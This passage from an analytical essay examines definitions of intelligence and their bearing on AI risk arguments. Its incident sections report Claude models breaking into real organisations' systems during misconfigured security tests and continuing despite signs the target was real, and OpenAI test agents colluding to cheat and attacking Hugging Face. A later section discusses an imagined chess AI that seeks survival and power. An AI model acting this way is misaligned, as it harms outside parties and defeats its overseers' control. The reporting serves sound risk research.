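The rule also does well when the importance of the cues falls off steeply. Suppose the correct weights for three cues are 4, 2 and 1. The top cue outweighs the other two together, so adding the lower cues can never reverse its decision, and take-the-best loses no accuracy by stopping early. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the two lower cues can together outweigh the top one, and the rule will sometimes be wrong where a weighted sum would be right.

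Critics can fairly reply that three points is a small margin and that ordinary regression is not the strongest method for comparison. Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that their heuristics only came close to more elaborate Bayesian methods. In 2018 the psychologist Paula Parpart and two colleagues proved that take-the-best is equivalent to an extreme case of Bayesian inference, with ordinary regression at the other end of the same scale. Methods in between did better than both in their simulations, which suggests that giving weak evidence a small weight is better than ignoring it. It is also unclear how many people use the rule. Todd and Gigerenzer found signs of it in the laboratory, especially under time pressure, but many participants seemed to use more complex strategies.

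The contest is weak evidence that specialised rules will always beat large general systems. A simple rule's advantage shrinks as data accumulate, and developers train language models on far more data than these 20 sets contained. Someone also has to rank the cues and notice which rule suits which environment. An agent that could do this itself in unfamiliar environments would have much of what other researchers call general problem-solving.

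### Ants, octopuses and bodies

The desert ant navigates by distance and direction, and it measures distance by counting its steps. If it walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, its nest is 50 metres away, roughly south-west, and the ant can run straight there across ground with no landmarks.

In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested the step-counting by attaching stilts to ants that had walked ten metres from their nest. The ants went about fifteen metres on the way back before looking for home, because the same number of steps took them further. Ants with shortened legs began looking after about six metres. The method would fail in a forest because constant detours round fallen branches and undergrowth would let small errors build up.

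The octopus raises a different problem, about where the agent ends. Oldenburg and colleagues use it because its arms do much of its neural processing and act partly on their own. A realist can say that a single process is spread through the body. A pluralist answers that one can't separate the octopus's intelligence from the arms and the sea floor they explore. The same question comes up in testing AI. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness, so a tester has to test Astra and the harness together to learn what the system can do.

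The American psychologist James Gibson put even more weight on the environment than Simon did. He described surroundings by their "affordances", the actions they make possible for a particular animal. A sparrow can perch on a thin branch, for example, but a crow cannot. For an AI agent, affordances include the tools and permissions its operators provide, so two copies of one model running on the same computer can have very different environments.

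Supporters of the embodied view think intelligence depends on having a body that acts in the world. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, count embodiment among the ingredients of the highest human achievements, along with language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness. They think chatbots now lack only embodiment and, apparently, awareness. But a system may not need a body to deal with its surroundings. Vera and Simon, in *Situated Action*, describe an ordinary information-processing system that turns what it senses into symbols and uses other symbols to control what it does. An AI agent that reads a web page and fills in a form fits this description. Lacking a body limits what such an agent can do in a kitchen or a mine much more than what it can do with a bank account.

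### Cells and tissues

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, extends the idea of intelligence to living things without brains. In one of the experiments behind this idea, described in Scientific American, flatworms learned to find liver in dishes with a rough floor and then had their heads removed. The tails grew new heads and brains, and the regrown worms went for the food sooner than worms that had lived in smooth dishes. Levin has shown that ordinary cells can store information in subtle changes in electric fields. In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) argue that biologists should treat cells and tissues as agents with agendas of their own.

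Levin uses the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as reaching the same goal by different means when circumstances change. An electrical pattern in a flatworm's body determines how many heads the worm will grow if it is cut. Researchers can rewrite this pattern, so a worm with one head can carry a pattern for two.

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, turn this into a number by comparing an agent with a blind search, which makes random moves until it happens to reach the goal:

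K = log₁₀ (average cost of blind search / average cost of the agent's search)

If a blind search uses 10,000 units of energy and a cell uses 50, the ratio is 200 and K is 2.3. An agent that does no better than chance has a K of 0. When a task has independent stages, their K values add, so a stage with a K of 2 and one with a K of 3 can give a total of 5. Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the measure to amoebas that move towards a chemical signal, and to flatworms that grow new heads after barium destroys the old ones. They estimate that these organisms search between 200 and a sextillion (10²¹) times as efficiently as chance, so K runs from about 2.3 to 21.

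The flatworms do better than chance, but K is hard to use for ranking different agents. A blind search that picks at random from 1,000 options, with repeats allowed, takes 1,000 tries on average to find the right one, so even an agent that succeeds on its first try has a K of only 3. In a space of 10²¹ options, an agent that needs a billion tries still has a K of 12. A high K may therefore reflect the size of the problem more than how clever the agent is. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is only as good as the blind search used for comparison. K also depends on which states, moves and goals researchers include in the problem, much as Legg and Hutter's score depends on the choice of programming language.

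A K calculated without any obstacles also doesn't distinguish an intelligent agent from a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The marble gets there far sooner than one that moves at random, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. James's definition helps separate the two, because a ridge across the bowl would stop the marble, while an intelligent agent would find a way round. Chis-Ciure and Levin do include unforeseen obstacles in their definition of intelligence.

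Chis-Ciure and Levin also answer critics who object to calling any of this cognition. The philosopher Fred Adams thinks genuine cognition needs internal states that can represent the world correctly or incorrectly. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that the flatworm's pattern represents a body that does not yet exist, and that growing tissue can misread such patterns. Other reviewers found that experiments on learning in single cells were often hard to repeat. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that this work is difficult and say their vocabulary should be judged by whether it leads to new discoveries.

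Someone defending a computer system needs to know how many attempts an attacker will need, which K would not measure even if everyone agreed how to calculate it. An attacker who needs 10²⁰ attempts where blind search needs 10³⁰ has a K of 10 but will never get in, while one who needs 10 attempts where blind search needs 1,000 has a K of only 2 and will get in within minutes.

### If every survivor is intelligent

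Pluralism risks making the word "intelligence" meaningless, since grass and bacteria fit their environments just as people do. Desmond and Haslam come close to accepting this in *What is intelligent life?* They regard every living species as equally successful and think "intelligence" is a label people invented for a mixture of traits that helped their own ancestors.

*Cognition spaces* (2026) describes the same worry about trivial definitions, along with a reply from researchers in Levin's field. They say experiments should decide whether methods from the study of behaviour give practical advantages when applied to cells or machines. This is a reasonable way to do biology, but it doesn't restore the contrast between more and less intelligent agents that the argument for danger relies on.

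Pothos and Widdows keep some of the contrast by separating individuals from species. Pigeons can fly home from more than 100 kilometres away, but we don't call one pigeon intelligent for doing so, because evolution gave nearly all pigeons this skill. Pothos and Widdows credit that intelligence to the species. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because its training resembles both evolution and an individual's education.

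Oldenburg and colleagues suggest instead studying the danger that one agent poses to another, which depends on both agents. The brown tree snake lives among birds in Australia and New Guinea without wiping them out. Around 1950 it reached the Pacific island of Guam, probably in military cargo, and within a few decades ten of the island's twelve native forest birds had disappeared. The snake was no more intelligent on Guam than at home, but the birds there had no defences against it, so studying the snake alone would not have revealed the danger.

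Desmond and Haslam note that a virus shut down much of the world's travel in 2020 "without having any notion of what humans even are". An AI system could likewise cause a disaster without being generally intelligent.

But these examples support only part of the argument for danger. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, but people were able to eradicate it because the virus could not foresee a vaccination campaign and work against it. The fourth step of the argument, that people could lose control for good, is much more likely to happen with an opponent that can anticipate what people will do. This takes planning of the kind that Bostrom's definition of intelligence includes.

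### Whether skill carries over

The ecological view gives some reason to doubt that AI would gain decisive influence over the world. If skill is specific to an environment, a model that excels at problems in a data centre may do badly elsewhere. Desmond and Haslam give the example of a squirrel that freezes in front of a car, which protects it from predators that notice movement but not from traffic. Much of a model's training consists of well-defined tasks with quick feedback, which are uncommon in politics and business.

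How far a skill carries over from one environment to another depends on what the two have in common. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe the trick of catching a moving target by moving so as to keep it at a constant visual angle. Bats, birds and dragonflies catch prey this way, and dogs use it to catch Frisbees. The trick works in all these settings because the geometry is the same.

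Software also has much the same structure in different places. Banks, hospitals, warehouses and power companies use many of the same operating systems and programming languages that models practise on. A model's niche, in the biologist's sense, therefore already includes much of the software that runs the economy. It is growing as companies connect agents to their records and redesign their systems so that agents can use them. People are reshaping one blade of Simon's scissors, the environment, to fit the other, the agent. An AI can gain influence this way without becoming more capable. So the concern that skill is local has some force for farming or diplomacy, but little for computer networks.

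### Models that took the internet for a simulation

In 2026 several of Anthropic's models showed that skill can carry over to the real world without judgement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer assessment. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but an error in setting up the test environment had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

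The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which put harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a real security company's database. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and it treated even the companies that examined its software as characters in the exercise. Anthropic later showed the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so at only about 1% of its steps.

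Poor fit may explain part of this. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. That assumption was usually right in training but wrong on the open internet, like the squirrel's instinct on a road, though here the consequences fell on other people. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because Anthropic found no single root cause and this kind of biased reasoning did not become more common during training.

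A mistaken belief that the target was simulated can't fully explain the model's behavior. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which its output mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. Anthropic calls this recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. The model abandoned its original route only after a flat statement that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

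Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete copy. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they were doing. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence that agents can cause harm by pursuing ordinary goals in the wrong place than that models seek power for its own sake.

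An ecological definition changes what developers should do here, since a higher score on a capability test would not have prevented any of this. They can isolate tests properly and train models in more varied environments, including some where the task is impossible and the right response is to give up. Anthropic added more such environments to the training of a partly trained version of Mythos 5. That version's median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4 for the released version.

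It is harder to find out whether such training works outside the laboratory. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% respectively, and only after saying, this time correctly, that their surroundings were fake. The lower rates are encouraging, but they don't show how often these models would mistake a real company for part of an exercise.

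## Collective intelligence: groups, institutions and populations of agents

An agent's surroundings usually include other agents, and a group can sometimes achieve what its members could not achieve alone, a capacity called collective intelligence. It matters to the argument that AI is dangerous because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, and many systems working together could pose a threat even if none of them would be a concern alone.

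People use the phrase "collective intelligence" for three things. In the strictest sense, a group is collectively intelligent if it beats its best member. Suppose three people, working alone, can solve 12, 15 and 18 clues of a crossword. They meet this standard if they solve 24 together, but not if they solve 16, which is above their average but below the strongest solver's 18. Psychologists also use the phrase for a common factor, like Spearman's *g*, that makes some groups better than others across many tasks. Anthropologists are more interested in knowledge that a population builds up over generations, such as how to make a canoe, which few people could work out alone in a lifetime.

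A group can have one of these without the others. For example, a team might beat rival teams at every task but do worse on each than its cleverest member would have done alone.

### A common factor in group performance

The best-known evidence for a common factor comes from *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), in which Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, and then played draughts against a computer. The second had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design problem.

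One factor, called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variance in group scores in the first study and 44% in the second. The next factor accounted for 18% and 20%. The percentages for *c* are similar to those for the first factor in individual intelligence tests, which usually accounts for 30% to 50%. In the first study, *c* also correlated with the groups' results at draughts (r = 0.52).

Surprisingly, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15 across both studies) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41, in the groups that wore devices to record who spoke). These correlations compare groups with each other, so they don't show that any group beat its best member.

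Later researchers disputed the result. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a 2025 study of what makes pairs of people perform well, summarises several of the objections. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found that a general factor explained little of the variation in performance. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis found no dominant factor in groups that communicated by text. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta did find one, but attributed most of it to the members' individual intelligence. They found no significant effect of turn-taking or social sensitivity.

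*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined the available studies. Across eight samples with 857 groups, the collective intelligence factor, *c*, correlated at 0.26 with performance on a separate task, explaining about 7% of the variance. In the five samples that also measured individual intelligence, members' average IQ correlated with that performance at only 0.06. This seems to favour *c*, but three earlier meta-analyses, covering other studies of groups, had put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at about 0.28. The paper also reports that every attempt to reproduce the factor by Woolley or her collaborators succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect the main correlations reliably.

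*The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), the most recent analysis, covers 1,356 groups and supports three factors beneath a general one. So some small groups are probably better than others at a range of tasks, but it is unsettled whether one general factor explains this. Nearly all the studies put a handful of people together for a few hours, so they also provide little evidence about organisations with thousands of members.

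### Knowledge that outlasts its makers

In 2013 Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested whether larger groups are better at keeping and improving what they know. They showed players of a computer game how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then divided them into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 whose members could copy one another. The larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved the designs more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

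One reason is that a large group has more chances to keep a good copy. If each player has a 30% chance of making a usable net, the chance that nobody succeeds is 49% in a group of two and 0.3% in a group of sixteen. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who finds an improvement by chance.

Having more people to learn from does not always help. In 2019 Nicolas Fay and three colleagues had 543 people make paper planes over several "generations", and each person could study planes made by one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew further from generation to generation only when people had one predecessor to learn from. People with two or four predecessors had better planes available to study, but failed to take advantage of them.

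AI changes how this accumulation works. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes language models as the "cultural ratchet" made computationally active. The cultural ratchet is the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term for how knowledge builds up without each generation having to start again. A model begins with much of what people have written down, and its developers can copy whatever it adds without any loss. A population of AI agents therefore doesn't need to be large to avoid losing knowledge. A larger population would still be better at finding improvements, provided the agents didn't all try the same thing.

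Accumulated knowledge can make an agent more dangerous, but it isn't an agent. A library, for example, contains more information than any reader knows and has no goals. The argument that collective intelligence is dangerous depends on a group being able to act on what it knows. Companies and states are the obvious existing examples of such groups.

### Whether companies are already superintelligent

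Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the wider economy, and write that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". Likewise, no employee of an aircraft manufacturer knows how to build an entire airliner. If companies and states are already superintelligent, people have lived with superintelligence for centuries. One could take this as evidence that we can control it, or cite the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cancer as evidence that we can't.

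In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call human organisations "superintelligent" in one passage. But their working standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system must also work at least about ten times faster. No company meets this standard, because the system has to beat organisations of about that size.

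Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helps to separate what companies have from what they lack. He distinguishes three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, much as people are better at it than chimpanzees.

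Companies resemble Bostrom's collective superintelligence, but today's companies can't qualify because he defines it as exceeding anything that now exists. They have little of the speed or quality that define his other two forms. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with help from expert advisers. A group does well on problems that it can divide into parts. When a problem depends on a single insight, adding people mostly improves the odds that one of them has it.

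A group of AI agents could combine all three forms. The table draws partly on Genewein and colleagues' list of the advantages of digital intelligence.

| | Company of people | Group of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Human thought and working hours set the limit | Rises with computing power |
| Adding a member | Months of hiring and training | Copying a file, including the memory of past work |
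| Communication | Speech and documents, usually through layers of managers | Very fast, and identical models can share what they learn directly |
| Errors | Vary with people's training and experience | Often the same in every copy |
| Refusal | Employees can object, resign or alert the authorities | If one copy accepts an order, the others probably will too |

Faster thinking can speed up a project even when adding workers no longer does. Suppose a tenth of a project consists of steps that must be done in sequence, and any number of workers can share the rest. A thousand workers will finish about ten times as fast as one, and a million will hardly do better, because the sequential steps take as long as before. If every worker also thinks ten times as fast, the project goes about a hundred times as fast. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that work gains less from faster thinking when it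 has to wait for a chemical reaction or a factory.

Better communication could also change how organisations are structured. Large companies need layers of managers partly because a chief executive can't talk to 50,000 people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to everyone. It would then depend less on summaries that lose detail at each level of management.

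The difference in the last row of the table affects how far people's experience with companies applies to AI. A company that plans something seriously harmful needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. This safeguard often fails, but it makes large conspiracies risky. Copies of one model would provide a similar safeguard only if developers had trained the model to refuse, and a flaw in that training would affect every copy.

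### When every copy makes the same mistake

Groups often outperform their individual members because different people make different mistakes. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is correct 94% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the vote is correct only 80% of the time, the same as one person alone.

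Copies of one model are much closer to the second case. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) simulated 8,000 office tasks under seven ways of organising agents. For open-ended debate, the most efficient number of agents was one, however much their errors overlapped. With more structured communication, groups of five to ten could be worthwhile. But Liu chose the formulas for the benefits and drawbacks of coordination, so the simulation shows what follows from those assumptions rather than how real agents behave.

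Liu's runs with real commercial models are more direct evidence, although there were only twelve for each arrangement. A single agent scored 92 out of 100 for quality, and agents with a shared memory scored 94. After an adjustment for coordination overhead, the single agent scored 81 and the agents with a shared memory scored 45. The tasks were small, and a single model could already do them well, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains on work too big or varied for one agent.

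Shared errors could sometimes protect people. If every copy of a model makes the same mistake about a security system, running a thousand copies won't get an attacker in. But shared errors are dangerous when agents are supposed to check each other's work, because a reviewer will approve mistakes it would have made itself.

### General intelligence as a patchwork

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. They call this a "patchwork AGI". Discussions of AGI usually assume that it will first appear as a single model in one company's laboratory, where the company can test it.

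One example is the production of a financial report. One agent coordinates the work and has a second find market news and company filings. A third extracts the figures from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because the best available model costs more than most tasks justify, so businesses buy cheap specialised agents that are good enough. Standard protocols already let agents find one another, exchange messages and use the same tools. The network could become generally capable gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for assigning work. It could also include people. If agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues still count the result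 as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

This might happen without anyone noticing, because companies test models one at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They also propose rules for markets in which agents trade with each other.

Since the paper appeared, single models have become much broader, which weakens the prediction that a patchwork will come first. One leading model with tools for searching and running code can now do all four jobs in the example. The argument about cost remains stronger, because a company may still prefer several cheap agents to an expensive one. Even if a single general model comes first, companies will connect its copies to other agents, so tests of isolated models could still underestimate what the network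 can do.

Evans and colleagues go further and call the idea of a single superintelligent mind almost certainly wrong. They think that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, came from new ways of organising minds, and they expect AI to continue the pattern. They also cite their own research, in which the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produced something like a debate in their chains of thought, with different viewpoints that questioned and corrected each other. Encouraging this style improved the models' accuracy.

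The finding supports the view that debate is a good way to reason. It gives less support to the conclusion that future intelligence will consist of many minds, since one set of weights produced every side of the debate. A society of a billion agents could likewise consist mostly of copies of a few models with similar goals. Evans and colleagues warn that fear of a single mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist, but a billion copies with the same goal could pose much the same problem as one mind.

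Genewein and colleagues list four possible routes to ASI: larger scale, new algorithms, AI that improves AI, and groups of agents. A group could work under central direction, like a company, or coordinate through prices, like a market. They consider it an open question whether near-identical agents can gain much from working together, since human groups benefit from diversity as well as from doing many things at once. They still find it hard to deny that billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would together amount to superintelligence. If so, the first step of the argument for danger doesn't require a single mind smarter than every person.

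### What happened on a social network for AI agents

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and reply to each other, opened in January 2026. Evans and colleagues called it an "embryonic" glimpse of a society of interacting minds. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether Moltbook's two million agents showed collective intelligence. The researchers' own agents posed as ordinary members, posted three kinds of problem and waited for replies.

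| Problem posted | Posts | Posts with no reply | Results where agents replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 of 35 threads reached the right answer |
| School arithmetic, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90% | 11 of 17 replies were correct |
| Counting, where each agent adds the next number | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies were correct |

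GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that many Moltbook agents run on, scored 7.0% and 15.7% on the full set of hard questions when they worked alone. The network scored 0.14%, mostly because so few posts got a reply. On the 35 questions that did get replies, which give a fairer comparison, GPT-5.2 got five right, Sonnet seven and the threads three. In another part of the study, GPT-5.2 answered the same 35 questions again and got only three right, so these differences are too small to show that discussion made the answers worse.

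Li and colleagues also checked whether the threads contained useful hints. After removing comments that gave an answer, they showed the rest to nine models. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. Roughly three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many expressed praise or interest without attempting the problem.

The arithmetic results are the most informative. Of the 12 replies that tried to solve a problem, 11 succeeded, so the agents could combine facts from several comments, but they rarely tried. The study is strong evidence that putting millions of capable agents in one place isn't enough to make them work together. It provides only weak evidence about how well they would do so if they had a reason to.

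In an August study, *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue that the structure of the same network, Moltbook, limits its collective intelligence. They analysed 174,458 active agents and compared them with five human networks. They scored each discussion by how similar its members were in the number of discussions they joined, with 1 meaning that all had joined the same number. Moltbook averaged 0.41, compared with 0.69 for people meeting face to face at a conference and between 0.52 and 0.58 for the three online or academic networks with a score. A few very active agents dominated Moltbook, and most of the others commented without talking among themselves.

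To test whether structure causes the problem, Lu and colleagues ran 1,040 simulations of how a new convention spreads among 100 simple agents. When 5% of the agents started with the convention, about 91% ended up with it if they met in pairs, but fewer than 2% did if they met in threes or fives. When 15% started with it, groups of three reached 97%. The simulation's rules produced part of the difference between pairs and larger groups, because an agent in a pair could pick up the convention from one partner, while an agent in a larger group needed most of the others to have adopted it already. The study uses these results to advise having agents deliberate in groups of three or more, which is odd because a small minority spread its convention far better in pairs.

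Lu and colleagues then had 22 real language models discuss whether to adopt a rule about stating one's confidence in technical discussions. They stress that the equality score was the same for every model, but this was inevitable because the researchers decided who talked to whom. The agents' behavior varied enormously. Under identical conditions, almost no copies of GLM-5 adopted the rule, while almost all copies of GPT-5.4 did. So whether a group reaches agreement depends at least as much on the choice of model as on the group's structure. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how a convention spread, not the ability to solve problems.

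### Agents with a problem in common

In July 2026 a different group of agents cooperated on a large scale without anyone asking them to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill and intended each to work alone. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. Some of the agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other.

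*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Within hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. In about five days, some 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

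The agents developed an organisation. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to the coordinator. The agents also adopted conventions for claiming, pausing or vetoing work. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest.

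Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. If so, the group met the strict standard of beating its best member. But nobody has tested this by giving a single agent the same total computing power, and a lone agent with weeks to work might have reached the same milestones.

The same messages that let the agents cooperate also spread a false belief among them. The agents could produce answers that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around something that didn't exist.

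The investigators had so much material that they had to analyse much of it with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also lacked records of a small part of the communication. The exact counts may therefore be wrong, but this wouldn't change the main finding that the agents they studied organised themselves.

Incentives probably explain the contrast with Moltbook. A Moltbook agent gains nothing by solving a stranger's arithmetic problem. The OpenAI agents all faced the same obstacle, and one general solution would have helped them all, so each had a reason to read the others' messages and add to them. A shared problem also makes it easier to divide the work, because every agent can tell which parts remain.

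Other differences may have contributed. The agents that cooperated were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and many were there because they had already looked for a way to cheat. They ran on newer models than GPT-5.2, including one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. An experiment could separate these explanations by putting the same models on one message board, with a shared goal in some runs and unrelated goals in others.

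Until someone does this, Moltbook's failures offer little reassurance about the agents that companies use for work. Companies give their agents tasks, often the same task to many copies, and build channels for them to communicate, so the conditions are much closer to those of the OpenAI test than to those of a social network.

### Losing influence without a superintelligence

The OpenAI agents broke rules, and people could identify what they had done and stop them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no single AI system were superintelligent or tried to seize power. This might happen without any rules being broken.

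Their argument starts from the premise that companies and states serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they depend on people's cooperation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that loses this cooperation is in trouble, so it has to take some account of what people want.

AI could remove institutions' dependence on people through a series of individually sensible steps. A company replaces some of its staff because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow or lose business. As wages shrink, the government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies and has less reason to listen to ordinary citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which often neglect their people. AI systems also write more of what people read and give more of the advice they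 act on. Each change makes the others harder to reverse, because those who gain economic power can use it to shape laws and opinion. People might still vote and own property, but their choices would eventually have little effect.

One objection is that people don't need jobs to have influence. Pensioners have a good deal of it, and citizens who owned shares in AI companies could live on the profits and keep their votes. But pensioners live in countries that still need most of their citizens. Property and votes are worth something only while a state enforces them, and the argument is about why a state would continue to do so. Broad ownership would help if people secured it while governments still depended on them.

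Another objection is that AI systems that do what people want would warn them if they were losing power. Someone could ask a trustworthy assistant whether a policy would leave citizens powerless, and what to do about it. This would deal with ignorance, but some of the pressure comes from competition. Every company might foresee the outcome and still be unable to stop unless its rivals did too. AI could also help people negotiate and enforce agreements, so it is unclear whether it would make the problem better or worse on balance.

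Critics can also question whether gradual disempowerment is a separate scenario. If the AI systems don't do what people want, the danger is the familiar one of misaligned AI. If they obey a few owners, the result is tyranny by those owners rather than a loss of control to machines. Gradual disempowerment has to lie between the two, with systems that obey particular instructions while the institutions they make up drift away from what anyone would choose. This middle ground exists, since markets and bureaucracies already produce results that none of their members want, such as overfished seas. How much of the future it covers depends on how long AI can replace most workers but can't take control outright.

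## From intelligence to danger: the argument premise by premise

The argument for danger works only if "intelligence" keeps one meaning from start to finish. Müller and Cannon argue that it doesn't. They reduce the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
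3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think both premises are true, but that each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. Premise 1 is about general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, which includes the ability to question goals as well as pursue them. Premise 2, the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a goal that is taken as given. When a word changes meaning partway through an argument, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as "rivers have banks" and "banks lend money" don't imply that rivers have something that lends money.

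Müller and Cannon argue that even if general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, orthogonality would hold only for the instrumental part of a superintelligent mind, and the rest could still change the mind's goals. They therefore look for a single meaning of "intelligence" that makes both premises true.

### If intelligence includes judging goals

Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to doubt that this was worth doing. Superintelligence by definition exceeds people in virtually all domains, so Müller and Cannon expect it to be capable of the same doubt. To defend orthogonality, someone would have to show that such an agent could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them, or would not act on the revised goals. Müller and Cannon find all four claims implausible because people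 sometimes reflect on a goal, revise it and act on the new one.

Müller and Cannon also consider two extra assumptions that might help the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other. A machine reflecting on its goals would then have nothing to discover, and orthogonality would still hold. But people who warn of extinction would have to admit that it is bad only by their own standards, and Müller and Cannon say that none of them has stated or defended this view. The second is that a machine might see what is right and have no motivation to do it. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both moral insight and the motivation to act on it, and Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon reply that an argument based on missing motivation would have to be defended separately and would no longer need orthogonality.

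### The chess program and its board

Both premises could instead be about instrumental intelligence. A chess program can find better moves than any person, but it has no information about the world beyond the board, so it can't threaten anyone. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess program that becomes dangerous when it works out that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would help it win. It may even decide to kill everyone who could interfere.

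Müller and Cannon point out that Omohundro's chess computer has stepped outside its "frame", the range of things it treats as relevant to the problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The chess computer has to think like the general. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can widen its frame enough to consider power stations would not also consider whether winning at chess is worth it.

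Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, vastly improved program for the board game Go. The standard argument assumes that the program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They call the line between such thoughts arbitrary. They conclude that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both premises true, though they acknowledge that they may have made a mistake. They add that instrumental AI could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

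### Häggström's reply
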